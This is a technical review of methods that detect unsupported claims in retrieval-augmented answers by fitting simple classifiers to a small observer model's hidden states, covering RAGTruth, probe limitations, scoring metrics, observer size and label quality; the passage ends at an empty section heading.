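# Detecting unsupported claims with a small model's internal activations and a simple classifier

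## Unsupported claims, activations and probes

When a large language model answers a question from a document, it can make claims the document does not support. People cannot check every answer by hand, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to catch these claims. In one method, a small language model reads the finished answer together with its source. As it reads, the model computes numbers called activations, and a program records some of them. A simple classifier, often logistic regression, then uses the recorded activations to estimate the probability that the answer contains an unsupported claim.

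*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) gives an example of what such a classifier has to catch. A user asked how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the source passage, 3D ultrasounds work best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model told the user to book between weeks 20 and 32 for the best pictures. The sentence reads well and both numbers appear in the passage, but the model used the wider range for the best pictures instead of the narrower one.

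An unsupported claim is a statement in a response that the supplied source contradicts or does not support. Many papers call this a "contextual hallucination". Niu and colleagues separate conflicts with the source from baseless additions to it, and grade each as evident or subtle. If a restaurant's record lists reservations as "false" and the model writes that the restaurant takes reservations, the conflict is evident. Writing "cooked onions" when the recipe lists only "onions" is a subtle addition.

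A claim can be true without being supported by the source. If a restaurant's record has no entry about payment and the model writes that the restaurant accepts credit cards, the claim is very probably true but still unsupported. Niu and colleagues gave a separate tag to claims that may be true but have no basis in the source, and applied it to 1,928 of the 14,289 spans they marked (13.5%). A claim can also be supported but false, as when a response faithfully copies an error from its source. Some papers on "hallucination" study unsupported claims, and others study false ones. *FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024), for instance, uses the word for wrong answers that a model gives from memory, with no source in the prompt. A detector that works for one problem may be useless for the other.

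### Retrieval and the parts of a transformer

Most of the interest in unsupported claims comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, adds them to the prompt, and has a language model answer from them. This lets the model use information that is newer or more specialised than its training data, but the model can also ignore the passages, misread them or add to them. In the ultrasound case, the model made the error even though the prompt told it to base its answer strictly on the passages.

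To see what a classifier could pick up from a model that reads such an answer, it helps to know what happens inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In a model with about seven billion parameters, the vector typically has around 4,000 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector that was already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as two additions. If *x* is a token's vector on entering a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

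*x*′ = *x* + Attention(*x* and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

*x*″ = *x*′ + FeedForward(*x*′)

and *x*″ goes on to the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A hidden state is simply its value for one token after a given layer.

Attention is the only place where information moves from one token to another. An attention block has many heads working in parallel. Each head computes one weight for the current token and one for every token before it, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Since the source comes before the response in the input, a head at the "32" in the ultrasound answer can draw on both "20 and 32" and "24 and 30" in the passage. The weights are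 natural to measure because they show where the head attended. But they are an imperfect guide to influence. Ferrando and colleagues point out that they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so a token with a large weight can still contribute very little if its vector is tiny.

The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. One common interpretation is that the block acts as a memory, where the first matrix detects patterns in the input and each detected pattern adds a stored vector from the second matrix to the stream. If so, heavy feed-forward activity could indicate that the model is drawing on what it learned in training and not on the source. A detector that relies on this interpretation still needs to be validated on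 data.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the residual stream is a sum, each score can be split into contributions from individual heads and feed-forward blocks. Applying the same projection to a hidden state from an earlier layer gives a provisional next-token prediction, though predictions from the first layers often make little sense.

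A single pass over finished text produces all the activations, even if another model wrote the text, so the small model doesn't need to write anything.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's activations, meaning that the model's own weights stay fixed throughout. For a yes-or-no question, the standard linear probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

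where *h* is the hidden state, *w* holds one learned weight for each of its dimensions, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This is logistic regression. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network: they take a reading and leave the network as it was. The question a probe puts to a layer is whether information about some factor is present there.

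When a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that the probe cannot use. Alain and Bengio placed probes along ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and had each one predict what the picture showed. The error rate was 99% at the input and 31% after the last block. No layer can add information about the picture that was not already in the pixels. The error rate fell because the later layers made that information easier for a linear classifier to use.

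A probe's success is also less informative than it looks. Alain and Bengio found that, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the random transformations in *untrained* layers were enough to cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. That score means little until it is compared with a baseline, such as a probe on a random network or on simpler features.

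A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so a classifier can also fit a modest training set by memorising individual examples. Belinkov describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They also trained the probe on randomised labels, which it could only memorise, and subtracted its score on those from its score on the real ones. The gap tended to be large for linear probes, but non-linear probes often scored well on both, which suggests that some of their apparent success came from their own capacity to memorise.

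Finally, a successful probe does not show that the model *uses* the information. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method, and it is one for anyone trying to explain a model's behaviour. It matters less to someone who only wants a working detector, because a detector needs only a dependable correlation between the activations and the label. However, a probe will learn from anything in the activations that correlates with the label in its training data, whether or not it relates to support, and that correlation may not hold in the next dataset.

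SAPLMA, an early detector of this type, is still used as a baseline. To build it, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, for example that hydrogen has atomic number 1 (true) or 34 (false). They fed each sentence to a language model and trained a small neural network on the hidden state of the final token, always testing it on a topic left out of training. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B. Prompting OPT-6.7b to judge the sentences itself, with a few worked examples, gave about 54%. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the classifier's accuracy was only 56% to 64%, depending on the layer. The sentences came with no source, and Azaria and Mitchell say explicitly that they study whether a sentence is true, not whether a source supports it. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk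 and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, cite a finding that SAPLMA's accuracy falls to chance when the test sentences are negated. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concludes that the apparent truthfulness such probes detect depends on superficial resemblance.

### Two datasets that recur

RAGTruth, the source of the ultrasound example, is the main dataset for unsupported claims. Niu and colleagues wrote 2,965 prompts and collected 17,790 responses by giving each prompt to six models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, and Llama 2 in three sizes. The prompts cover three tasks. In question answering, the model gets an everyday question and three retrieved passages. In data-to-text writing, it describes a restaurant or bar from a structured record and a few customer reviews. In summarisation, it condenses a news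 article.

Two annotators independently marked the unsupported spans in each response. They agreed on whether a response contained any such spans 91.8% of the time, and their span-level agreement was 78.8%. Responses on which they differed considerably went to a third review. When a field in a restaurant's record was empty, models often wrote as if the answer were "no". Niu and colleagues chose to count this as unsupported, and such cases make up 11.5% of all marked spans.

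Overall, 43.1% of the responses contain at least one marked span, but the rate varies widely by task and model. It is 68.6% for data-to-text writing and around 30% for the other two tasks. For Mistral 7B it is 66%, and for GPT-4 it is 14%. Researchers usually train on 15,090 of the responses and test on the remaining 2,700, of which 34.9% contain an unsupported claim (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026, *Grounding Probes*). By subtraction, the rate in the training part must be close to 45%, so the base rate differs between training and test even in the standard split.

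*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is larger and more artificial. It takes 10,000 items each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation from existing datasets, which already supplied a correct answer for every item. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers for each item under two styles of instruction, then picked the more plausible one in a further step. For the question of which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road, the correct answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the invented one is U.S. Highway 70. The wrong answers are therefore errors that a model made on request, and they differ from the correct answers in authorship as well as accuracy. The dataset also has 5,000 ChatGPT replies to general queries. Human labellers found hallucinated content in 19.5% of them, but these replies had no supplied source.

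### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten responses, four of which contain an unsupported claim.

| Score | Contains an unsupported claim? |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | yes |
| 0.85 | yes |
| 0.74 | no |
| 0.66 | yes |
| 0.58 | no |
| 0.41 | no |
| 0.35 | yes |
| 0.22 | no |
| 0.15 | no |
| 0.08 | no |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the top five responses. Three of those are unsupported, so precision, the share of flags that are right, is 3/5 = 0.60. It catches three of the four unsupported responses, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. At a threshold of 0.3, the same detector flags seven responses, including all four unsupported ones. Precision falls to 0.57, recall rises to 1 and F1 rises to 0.73.

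AUROC doesn't need a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one unsupported and one supported response, in which the unsupported response has the higher score. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The unsupported responses at 0.92 and 0.85 score higher than all six supported ones, the one at 0.66 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than three. That is 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

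The base rate also affects the two measures differently. Duplicating each supported response, with the same score, leaves AUROC at 0.83 because unsupported responses still score higher in the same share of pairs. But it lowers precision at 0.5 from 0.60 to 3/7, or 0.43.

F1 is easy to misread because it has no fixed value for guessing. On RAGTruth's test responses, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.349 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.52. GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 when Niu and colleagues prompted it to find the unsupported claims. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.63, with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.47, so more than half of its alarms were false.

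Rathmayr and colleagues compared their best probe with LettuceDetect-large, a text classifier that marks unsupported spans directly. The probe ranked the test responses better, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.864, but at a threshold of 0.5 its F1 was lower, at 0.763 against 0.792.

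## Choosing the model that reads the text

A detector can take its activations from the model that wrote the response, or from a second model that reads the response afterwards. Early detectors mostly used the model that wrote the response. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes on a language model's internal representations in three tasks where the model had to stick to a source. Using the generator's own activations takes little extra compute, because the generator already produces them and the probe adds only one small calculation per token. The probe can also flag a claim while the model is still writing.

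The drawback of reading the generator's own activations is that companies selling access to closed models such as GPT-4 do not provide them. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) add in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* that a system that sends requests to several models would need a separate detector for each, and that a very large generator may be too expensive to run a second time just to check its output. A new version of the generator is also a problem, because the old probe's weights no longer match the new model's hidden states.

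An observer model needs only the source, question and response, and one extra pass over them. The probe then depends on the observer instead of the generator. Rathmayr and colleagues expect that a probe fitted to one observer's hidden states will not work on another's, and they require the same input template and numerical precision in use as in training. Switching observers means recomputing the training activations, which took them under an hour per model on an A100 data-centre graphics processor. Depending on the observer is less of a problem than depending on the generator, because whoever runs the detector decides when the observer changes.

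### Why a model can detect errors it did not make

Whether a source supports a claim depends on the two texts. The people who labelled RAGTruth compared each response with its source and could not see what happened inside the generator, so the observer model's input contains everything that determined the label. Singh and colleagues give essentially this argument for their design.

The observer's activations don't record how uncertain the generator was about each word, or whether the generator was drawing on the passage or on its training. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume in *InterpDetect* that the balance between source and stored knowledge can be measured in any model that reads the answer. I would not yet accept that as a description of the mechanism, because when a small model reads an answer that GPT-4.1 mini wrote, its feed-forward blocks hold its own stored knowledge and not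 GPT-4.1 mini's. The measurement may still correlate with the label, but this has to be tested on data.

None of the observer studies cleanly compared probing a separate model with probing the generator itself when a source was supplied. Rathmayr and colleagues did not fit a probe to a generator's own hidden states under the same conditions, and for two of RAGTruth's six generators they could not have. The nearest comparison is on responses from Llama 2 13B, where their 14B observer probe has an AUROC of 0.916 and ReDeEP, a detector that uses the generator's own attention and feed-forward activity, has 0.824. However, they trained the probe on 15,090 labelled responses, and ReDeEP's score did not use those labels.

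### The observer studies

Several studies had already probed a separate model before Rathmayr and colleagues published in October 2026, the first of them more than a year earlier. Rathmayr and colleagues wrote that they knew of none.

In *Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs* (May 2025), Belikova, Polev and colleagues looked for a detector that a company could train on a few hundred labelled examples and run on its own machines. They had Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B read GPT-3.5's answers to questions from electronics manuals, a set written by subject experts, and the question-answering part of RAGTruth. They took hidden states and lookback ratios from these models, sometimes compressed these features to 30 numbers, and trained three kinds of classifier on 50 to 1,000 examples. The best classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.72 on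 the manuals and between 0.81 and 0.82 on the other two sets.

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, July 2025) used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the much older and smaller GPT-2. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the final full stop. For two sets of news summaries, a GPT-4.1 model replaced one sentence of each summary with either a supported sentence or one containing an invented detail. The researchers also built ContraTales, 2,000 short stories in which the last sentence may contradict something earlier, as when a bald man goes for a haircut. The probe's F1 was 0.99 and 0.97 on the two news sets. The researchers acknowledge that these scores may be too high, because sentences a model writes on request can have giveaway features that natural errors lack.

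*InterpDetect* (October 2025) used Qwen3-0.6b, which has 0.6 billion parameters and is the smallest observer in the group apart from GPT-2 and one of Singh's models. The model read answers to questions about the financial reports of large US companies, some written by Qwen3-0.6b itself and the rest by GPT-4.1 mini. Tan, Huang and colleagues computed an external context score for every attention head and a parametric knowledge score for every layer, then gave these 476 scores to a support vector machine. F1 was 0.747 on the observer's own answers and 0.754 on GPT-4.1 mini's. In November 2025, Han, Band and colleagues published linear probes for individual claims in long answers, but the probes tested whether a claim was true, not whether a source supported it.

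In May 2026, Singh and colleagues compared seven observer models from three families plus Pythia 1.4B, with sizes from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They computed eighteen kinds of measurement, most of them from attention, hidden states and feed-forward blocks, and trained a combination of four classifiers on 72,135 examples from five datasets. They also trained a version on RAGTruth alone, which did better on that dataset than the first version.

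Rathmayr and colleagues used the simplest classifier on the most uniform data. They ran the RAGTruth responses through Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B and 14B) and Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at one middle layer, averaged over the response. They also compared these probes with the verdicts the same models gave when prompted, and ran experiments that left one generator out of training.

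### Observer size when the source is supplied

The four observer models in Rathmayr's study scored 0.879 (Qwen 3B), 0.884 (Qwen 7B), 0.888 (Llama 8B) and 0.894 (Qwen 14B). Scores rose with model size, but the whole spread is 0.015, and each score has a 95% interval of about ±0.013. A team that chose the 3B model would lose very little performance.

Pooling the three tasks, however, hides a larger difference on summaries, the hardest task, where scores range from 0.770 to 0.838 and the 14B model does best. The gap was also wider with less training data. In cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, the 3B model scored 0.733 and the 14B model 0.803. The advantage of size also depends on limiting the classifier's capacity, because larger models have longer hidden states, which give a classifier more room to memorise. When Rathmayr and colleagues fitted classifiers to the full hidden states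 with default settings, the 3B observer scored higher than the 14B one, at 0.851 against 0.801.

Singh and colleagues found a similarly narrow spread on RAGTruth, but not on their other datasets. ANLI consists of claims that people wrote to fool language models, MiniCheck-Synthetic pairs documents with machine-made claims, and MedHallu contains medical questions and answers. The table gives the AUROC for each.

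| Observer | RAGTruth | ANLI | MiniCheck-Synthetic | MedHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.825 | 0.886 | 0.784 | 0.974 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.819 | 0.881 | 0.803 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.814 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.965 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.824 | 0.901 | 0.809 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.835 | 0.938 | 0.838 | 0.990 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.819 | 0.917 | 0.834 | 0.983 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.837 | 0.927 | 0.835 | 0.985 |

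On RAGTruth, the best and worst observers are 2.3 points apart. The 3B Llama beats the 8B one by half a point, which is small enough to be chance on a test set of about 2,260 responses. Singh and colleagues present this result as evidence that a bigger model can make detection worse, and suggest that the arrangement of attention heads is responsible. On ANLI and MiniCheck-Synthetic, the three largest observers all beat the four smallest, by an average of 0.037. On RAGTruth, their average lead is 0.010.

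The seven results are also close together partly because three of the eighteen measurements barely depend on which model reads the text. One is the score from a separate, ready-made detector, Vectara's HHEM-2.1, and the other two are the length of the answer relative to the source and the share of words they have in common. The number of inputs also varies, from 491 for Gemma 2 2B to 2,135 for Llama 3 8B, so changing the model that reads the text also changes the classifier's task.

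O'Neill's results give a rough lower limit on model size. On one of the news sets, F1 was 0.78 with GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion parameters, and 0.98 with Gemma 2 9B. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Singh's 0.5B Qwen model does well, so how well a small model was trained probably matters as much as its size. On ContraTales, F1 was only 0.70 with the 9B model and 0.84 with the 27B model. If half of the stories end in a contradiction, flagging every story would give an F1 of 0.67, so the 9B probe was barely useful there.

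Further training can make up for an observer's smaller size. O'Neill and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings, with no examples of contradictions, and then refitted the probe. F1 rose from 0.75, the 9B model's score in a second comparison, to 0.89, which is higher than the 27B model's score without this training. A single model wrote all of these endings, so part of the gain may come from the observer learning what that model's correct sentences look like.

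### Facts recalled from memory

The results differ when there is no source and the detector must judge whether a claim is true. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on five models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They trained each detector on its own model's answers, which Claude had labelled using web searches, and then tested it on the other four models' answers. AUROC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the detector's own model. For a detector built on Mistral Small 24B, AUROC also stayed within 0.02 when it was trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers instead of Mistral's.

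Larger detectors did better on every generator's answers, and all the detectors did worse on answers from larger generators. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model states true facts that a small detector has never learned, so the detector cannot tell them from false ones. They also note that their detectors add small trainable adapters to the underlying model, and a larger model gets more adapter parameters, which could explain some of the larger detectors' advantage.

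Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found much the same on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trains them together with a linear probe, while the model stays frozen. They built detectors on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and each detector generally did best on answers from its own model. But the 32B detector was usually the best one for any given generator, even when a different model had written the answers. This suggests that reading the text with a larger model helps detection more than reading it with the model that generated it.

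With their plain linear probes, the trend across model sizes depended on the dataset. When each model's probe scored that model's own TriviaQA answers, AUROC fell slightly from the smallest model to the largest (0.766, 0.762 and 0.755). On medical exam questions, it rose from 0.514, close to guessing, to 0.737. These figures do not measure the detector's quality alone, because the answers change along with the model and a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

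Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, give a reason to prefer a *different* reader. They studied errors that a model repeats: it gives the same wrong answer in its main response and in all 15 further samples. These errors did not become rarer as models grew, whereas inconsistent errors did. They are also fairly specific to each model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made such an error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same one consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues therefore trained one probe on the generator and another on a second model that reads the answer, and combined their scores:

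score = (1 − λ) × generator's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose λ on validation data. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the generator's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Second model's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

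A 3B reader came within about 0.012 of the generator's probe. Combining the two helped, and it helped more when the reader came from a different model family. The 70B and 72B readers outperformed the generator's probe on their own. For Qwen2.5 72B, the best mixing weight λ was 1, which leaves the generator out.

Stored knowledge probably explains why size matters more in these studies. A small model can compare a date in an answer with a date in a passage, but without the passage it needs to have learned the date. The medical results fit this explanation, as does the fact that every detector performed worse on larger generators. Singh and colleagues also attribute the gain on MedHallu to biomedical knowledge.

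But it cannot be the whole explanation, because larger observers also did better on ANLI and ContraTales. Those datasets require inferring one statement from another, which larger models are also better at. Recognizing that a bald man has little use for a haircut, for example, takes little factual knowledge. Size seems to help whenever the small model cannot work out the answer, whether it lacks a fact or fails to draw the inference. Most unsupported claims in RAGTruth may be easy enough for a 3B model. None of these studies tested this directly by varying the observer's size on the same answers, with and without the source.

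### Asking the observer or reading its activations

Rathmayr and colleagues found that probes detected unsupported claims better than asking the observers directly. They gave each of their four observers the same text as before, asked whether the source failed to support any part of the response, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes, and the smallest gap for any one model was 0.166. Among the Qwen models, AUROC from prompting rose with size, from 0.661 at 3B to 0.728 at 14B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418, which is worse than guessing.

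Rathmayr and colleagues wrote a single prompt with no examples and did not adapt it to each model family. An unsuitable prompt could explain the Llama score, so they treat every prompted score as a lower bound on what the model could do.

The two methods also differ in that the probe learned from labelled responses and the prompted model was given none. The probe could therefore learn RAGTruth's own conventions, such as its rule for empty fields in a restaurant's record, while the prompted model had to guess them. MiniCheck, a model built to judge whether a document supports a claim, also lacked that training and scored only 0.663 on the same responses. So the gap shows that a trained probe is the better detector on this dataset, but it is weaker evidence that the hidden state contains information the model cannot express in an answer.

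*InterpDetect* has a comparable result with a much smaller model. When Tan, Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6b directly whether responses were unsupported, its F1 was 0.315 on its own answers and 0.448 on GPT-4.1 mini's, compared with about 0.75 for the classifier on both. Most of the gap comes from recall. On Qwen's own answers, the prompted model found 20% of the unsupported responses and the classifier found 90%, but the prompted model had higher precision (0.70 against 0.64). The two methods therefore use very different thresholds, and the F1 scores exaggerate how much better the classifier separates the responses.

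### Generators that the probe has not seen

An observer model can read text from any generator, but a probe trained on its activations may still rely on patterns specific to the generators in its training data. Rathmayr's probe was trained on responses from all six RAGTruth generators and scored between 0.811 (GPT-4) and 0.916 (Llama 2 13B) on test responses from the same six, so these scores don't show how well it would work on text from a new generator.

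Rathmayr and colleagues trained new probes with one generator left out and compared them with probes trained on the same amount of data with that generator included. Averaged over the six generators, the probes trained without the generator scored 0.002 to 0.004 higher, depending on the observer. For individual generators, their scores ranged from 0.012 lower to 0.027 higher.

This test has a weakness, because RAGTruth contains responses from all six generators to every source text. The probe still trains on five other responses to the same passages when GPT-4's are removed. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore ran a second version that kept the test passages out of training. Leaving out a generator then lowered the probe's score by 0.003 on average, with results for single generators ranging from 0.018 lower to 0.013 higher. They also measured the effect of swapping in other generators' responses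 to keep the training set the same size, which was about 0.001. They conclude that leaving out a generator lowers the score by at most about 0.02.

That is good evidence for generators similar to these six. But all six date from 2023, and three are sizes of Llama 2, so a probe tested on a Llama 2 model left out of its training data has usually been trained on the other two. The result is weaker evidence for a 2026 model whose errors are rarer and perhaps of a different kind.

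Singh and colleagues also report results for each RAGTruth generator, but these don't support their claim that the detector is not tied to any one model. Their processed data did not record which model wrote each response, so they divided the test set into six synthetic groups of 377 responses and named them after the generators. With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, the RAGTruth-only classifier scores between 0.814 and 0.849 across these groups, a much narrower range than Rathmayr and colleagues found when they recovered the real generators. Even with correct labels, the results would have shown only how well the detector does on generators whose responses it had trained on, since Singh and colleagues held none out.

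## Collecting and labelling training examples

The classifier learns what counts as unsupported from labelled examples, so it also learns from any mistakes in the labels. Random mistakes mostly add noise, which more data can average out. Systematic mistakes are worse, because the classifier can learn them as a rule, and its errors will count as correct on a test set with the same mistakes.

### Labels from people

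For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues paid annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields $25 an hour to mark unsupported spans. Each annotator saw a source and all six responses to it on one page. Two annotators labelled each response and usually agreed, but both could still have missed the same spans.

RAGTruth's original annotators seem to have missed many unsupported spans. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when annotators rechecked 408 of the test responses for a later project, RAGTruth++, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled nearly the whole test set. A language model picked out 1,546 responses (58%) where it disagreed with the original annotation, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They ended up with 1.68 times as many cases of unsupported content as before. They also tested their own detector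 on these labels, so they are not neutral judges, and the tenfold rise in spans probably reflects a stricter standard as well as oversights. Still, RAGTruth's training labels came from the same annotation process and probably have the same gaps, so a classifier trained on them will have learned to accept some unsupported text.

Annotating single sentences is hard even for trained people. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark whose annotators labelled each sentence as supported by the source, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it, or supplementary material. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate. When two annotators agreed, their label was correct 89% of the time.

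### Labels from other models

A language model can label thousands of sentences cheaply, and its labels are most reliable when it has something like a reference answer to check against. For *The HalluRAG Dataset*, Ridder and Schilling (2024) had GPT-4o write questions from recent Wikipedia sentences and copy out the answers. Smaller models then answered the questions, sometimes with the right passage and sometimes with an unrelated one. GPT-4o made four yes-or-no judgements about each sentence of an answer: whether it conflicted with the passage, whether the passage supported it, whether it contained factual information, and whether it declined to give a clear answer. A fixed table converted each combination of judgements into a label. GPT-4o's labels matched human ones on 268 of 274 sentences (97.8%). However, GPT-4o could look up the correct answer to each question, which a judge of open-ended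 summaries cannot do.

*InterpDetect* relied on models for a harder job. Tan and colleagues built their training set in six steps.

1. They drew 3,000 questions about financial reports from a dataset called FinQA.
2. They replaced the dataset's original answers with new ones from Qwen3-0.6b and, separately, from GPT-4.1 mini.
3. They ran LettuceDetect on each answer to mark unsupported spans, each with a confidence score.
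4. They asked two large language models whether the answer as a whole was unsupported. For Qwen's answers, the judges were Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. For GPT-4.1 mini's, Claude Sonnet 4 replaced gpt-oss-120b, so that no OpenAI model judged another.
5. They kept an answer if at least one judge agreed with LettuceDetect about it, which left 1,852.
6. They split these answers into 7,799 sentences, of which 4,406 counted as supported and 3,393 as unsupported.

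Tan and colleagues call step 5 a majority vote, but the majority had to include LettuceDetect. An answer was dropped only when both judges contradicted it. If nothing else removed answers, the judges did so for 38% of them, which suggests that LettuceDetect was often wrong on this material. *LettuceDetect* (2025) reports that the model was trained on RAGTruth, so it had learned from everyday questions, restaurant records and news, not from financial arithmetic.

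The judges also voted only on each answer as a whole, while the classifier was trained on individual sentences. If the second sentence of an answer is wrong but LettuceDetect marks the fourth instead, both judges correctly classify the answer as containing an error, and it stays in the dataset with two wrong sentence labels. The judges do not locate errors and cannot add spans that LettuceDetect missed.

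In an example from Tan and colleagues, a model was asked for the growth rate of a division's operating income. It divided −2161 by 10327 and gave the result as −20.7%. The correct result is −20.9%, so the figure is wrong even if the formula is right. LettuceDetect flagged the formula with a confidence of 0.80 and the figure 20.7 with a confidence of 0.58. Both judges called the answer unsupported, but their verdicts don't show whether the formula is also wrong.

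Tan and colleagues kept low-confidence spans and suspect that some are false positives. The instructions in their code repository include an optional confidence filter, shown with a threshold of 0.8. If applied to single spans, that filter would drop the figure in this example and keep the formula.

Training therefore pushes the classifier to imitate LettuceDetect. If LettuceDetect tends to mark formulas, for instance, the classifier will fit its training labels better by marking formulas as unsupported too. If LettuceDetect tends to miss a certain kind of error, the classifier will learn to treat sentences with that error as supported. On RAGTruth++, Yu and colleagues found that 91% of the text LettuceDetect marked was unsupported, but it marked only 13.5% of all the unsupported text. Those figures come from the kind of material LettuceDetect was trained on, and its errors on financial reports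 may differ.

If the classifier had learned to imitate the labelling pipeline's mistakes, the test set would not reveal it, because its labels came from the same pipeline. The results for GPT-4.1 mini's answers are consistent with such imitation. Of the answers labelled unsupported, GPT-5 flagged 66%, GPT-4.1 flagged 40%, and the small classifier flagged 94%. Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 mini's errors are too subtle for the other models to notice. Wrong labels would produce the same pattern, although at least one large judge had agreed with each label. Careful human labels for a few hundred test sentences could show which explanation is correct.

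### Sentences written to order

Researchers can also have a model write errors instead of searching for them. O'Neill and colleagues did this for their two sets of news summaries, with 1,000 examples in each. They gave GPT-4.1 mini an article, its correct summary and one sentence of that summary to replace. They asked for a sentence that seemed relevant but contained a made-up factual detail when they wanted an unsupported example, and for one containing only information from the article when they wanted a supported example. They limited both kinds of sentence to 40 words.

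This method takes little effort, and it gives equal numbers of both kinds and a known location for each error. But the labels record the instructions, which the model may not have followed. It may make an accidental mistake in a "supported" sentence, or invent a detail that turns out to follow from the article. Also, only the instructions for supported sentences asked for concision, so length alone might help a classifier tell the two kinds apart.

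ContraTales uses logical errors instead of invented details. Each story's opening is usually seven to ten sentences long. The first sentence sets a constraint, such as "Sarah was allergic to peanuts," and the rest describe everyday events without mentioning it again. The story then has two possible endings that are similar in structure and tone. In one, Sarah refuses a friend's peanut butter sandwich, and in the other she eats it. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples from detailed instructions and five sample stories, picked at random from a pool of 24. The two endings share most of their words, so looking for new names or phrases does little to help a detector tell them apart.

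Some of these labels are debatable. In one story Laura does not own a smartphone, and the "contradictory" ending has her send a text to reserve a table, which any mobile phone can do. More importantly, the correct endings are often not supported by the story in RAGTruth's sense. In one correct ending, Sarah refuses a sandwich offered by a friend, but neither the offer nor the refusal appears in the opening. A classifier trained on ContraTales therefore learns to accept new details that are consistent with the story, whereas one trained on the news summaries learns to flag them. Pooling the two sets would give a classifier conflicting labels for such details.

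Ridder and Schilling collected naturally occurring errors instead of errors written on request, which can have giveaway features. About 21% of the sentences from Llama 2 7B and 10% of those from Mistral 7B were unsupported, so they needed many more sentences than if they had requested the same number of errors. Natural responses can have giveaway features too. Dubanowska and colleagues warn that artefacts in RAGTruth may correlate with its labels, partly because unsupported claims are much more common in one of its tasks.

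### Labelling sentences or whole responses

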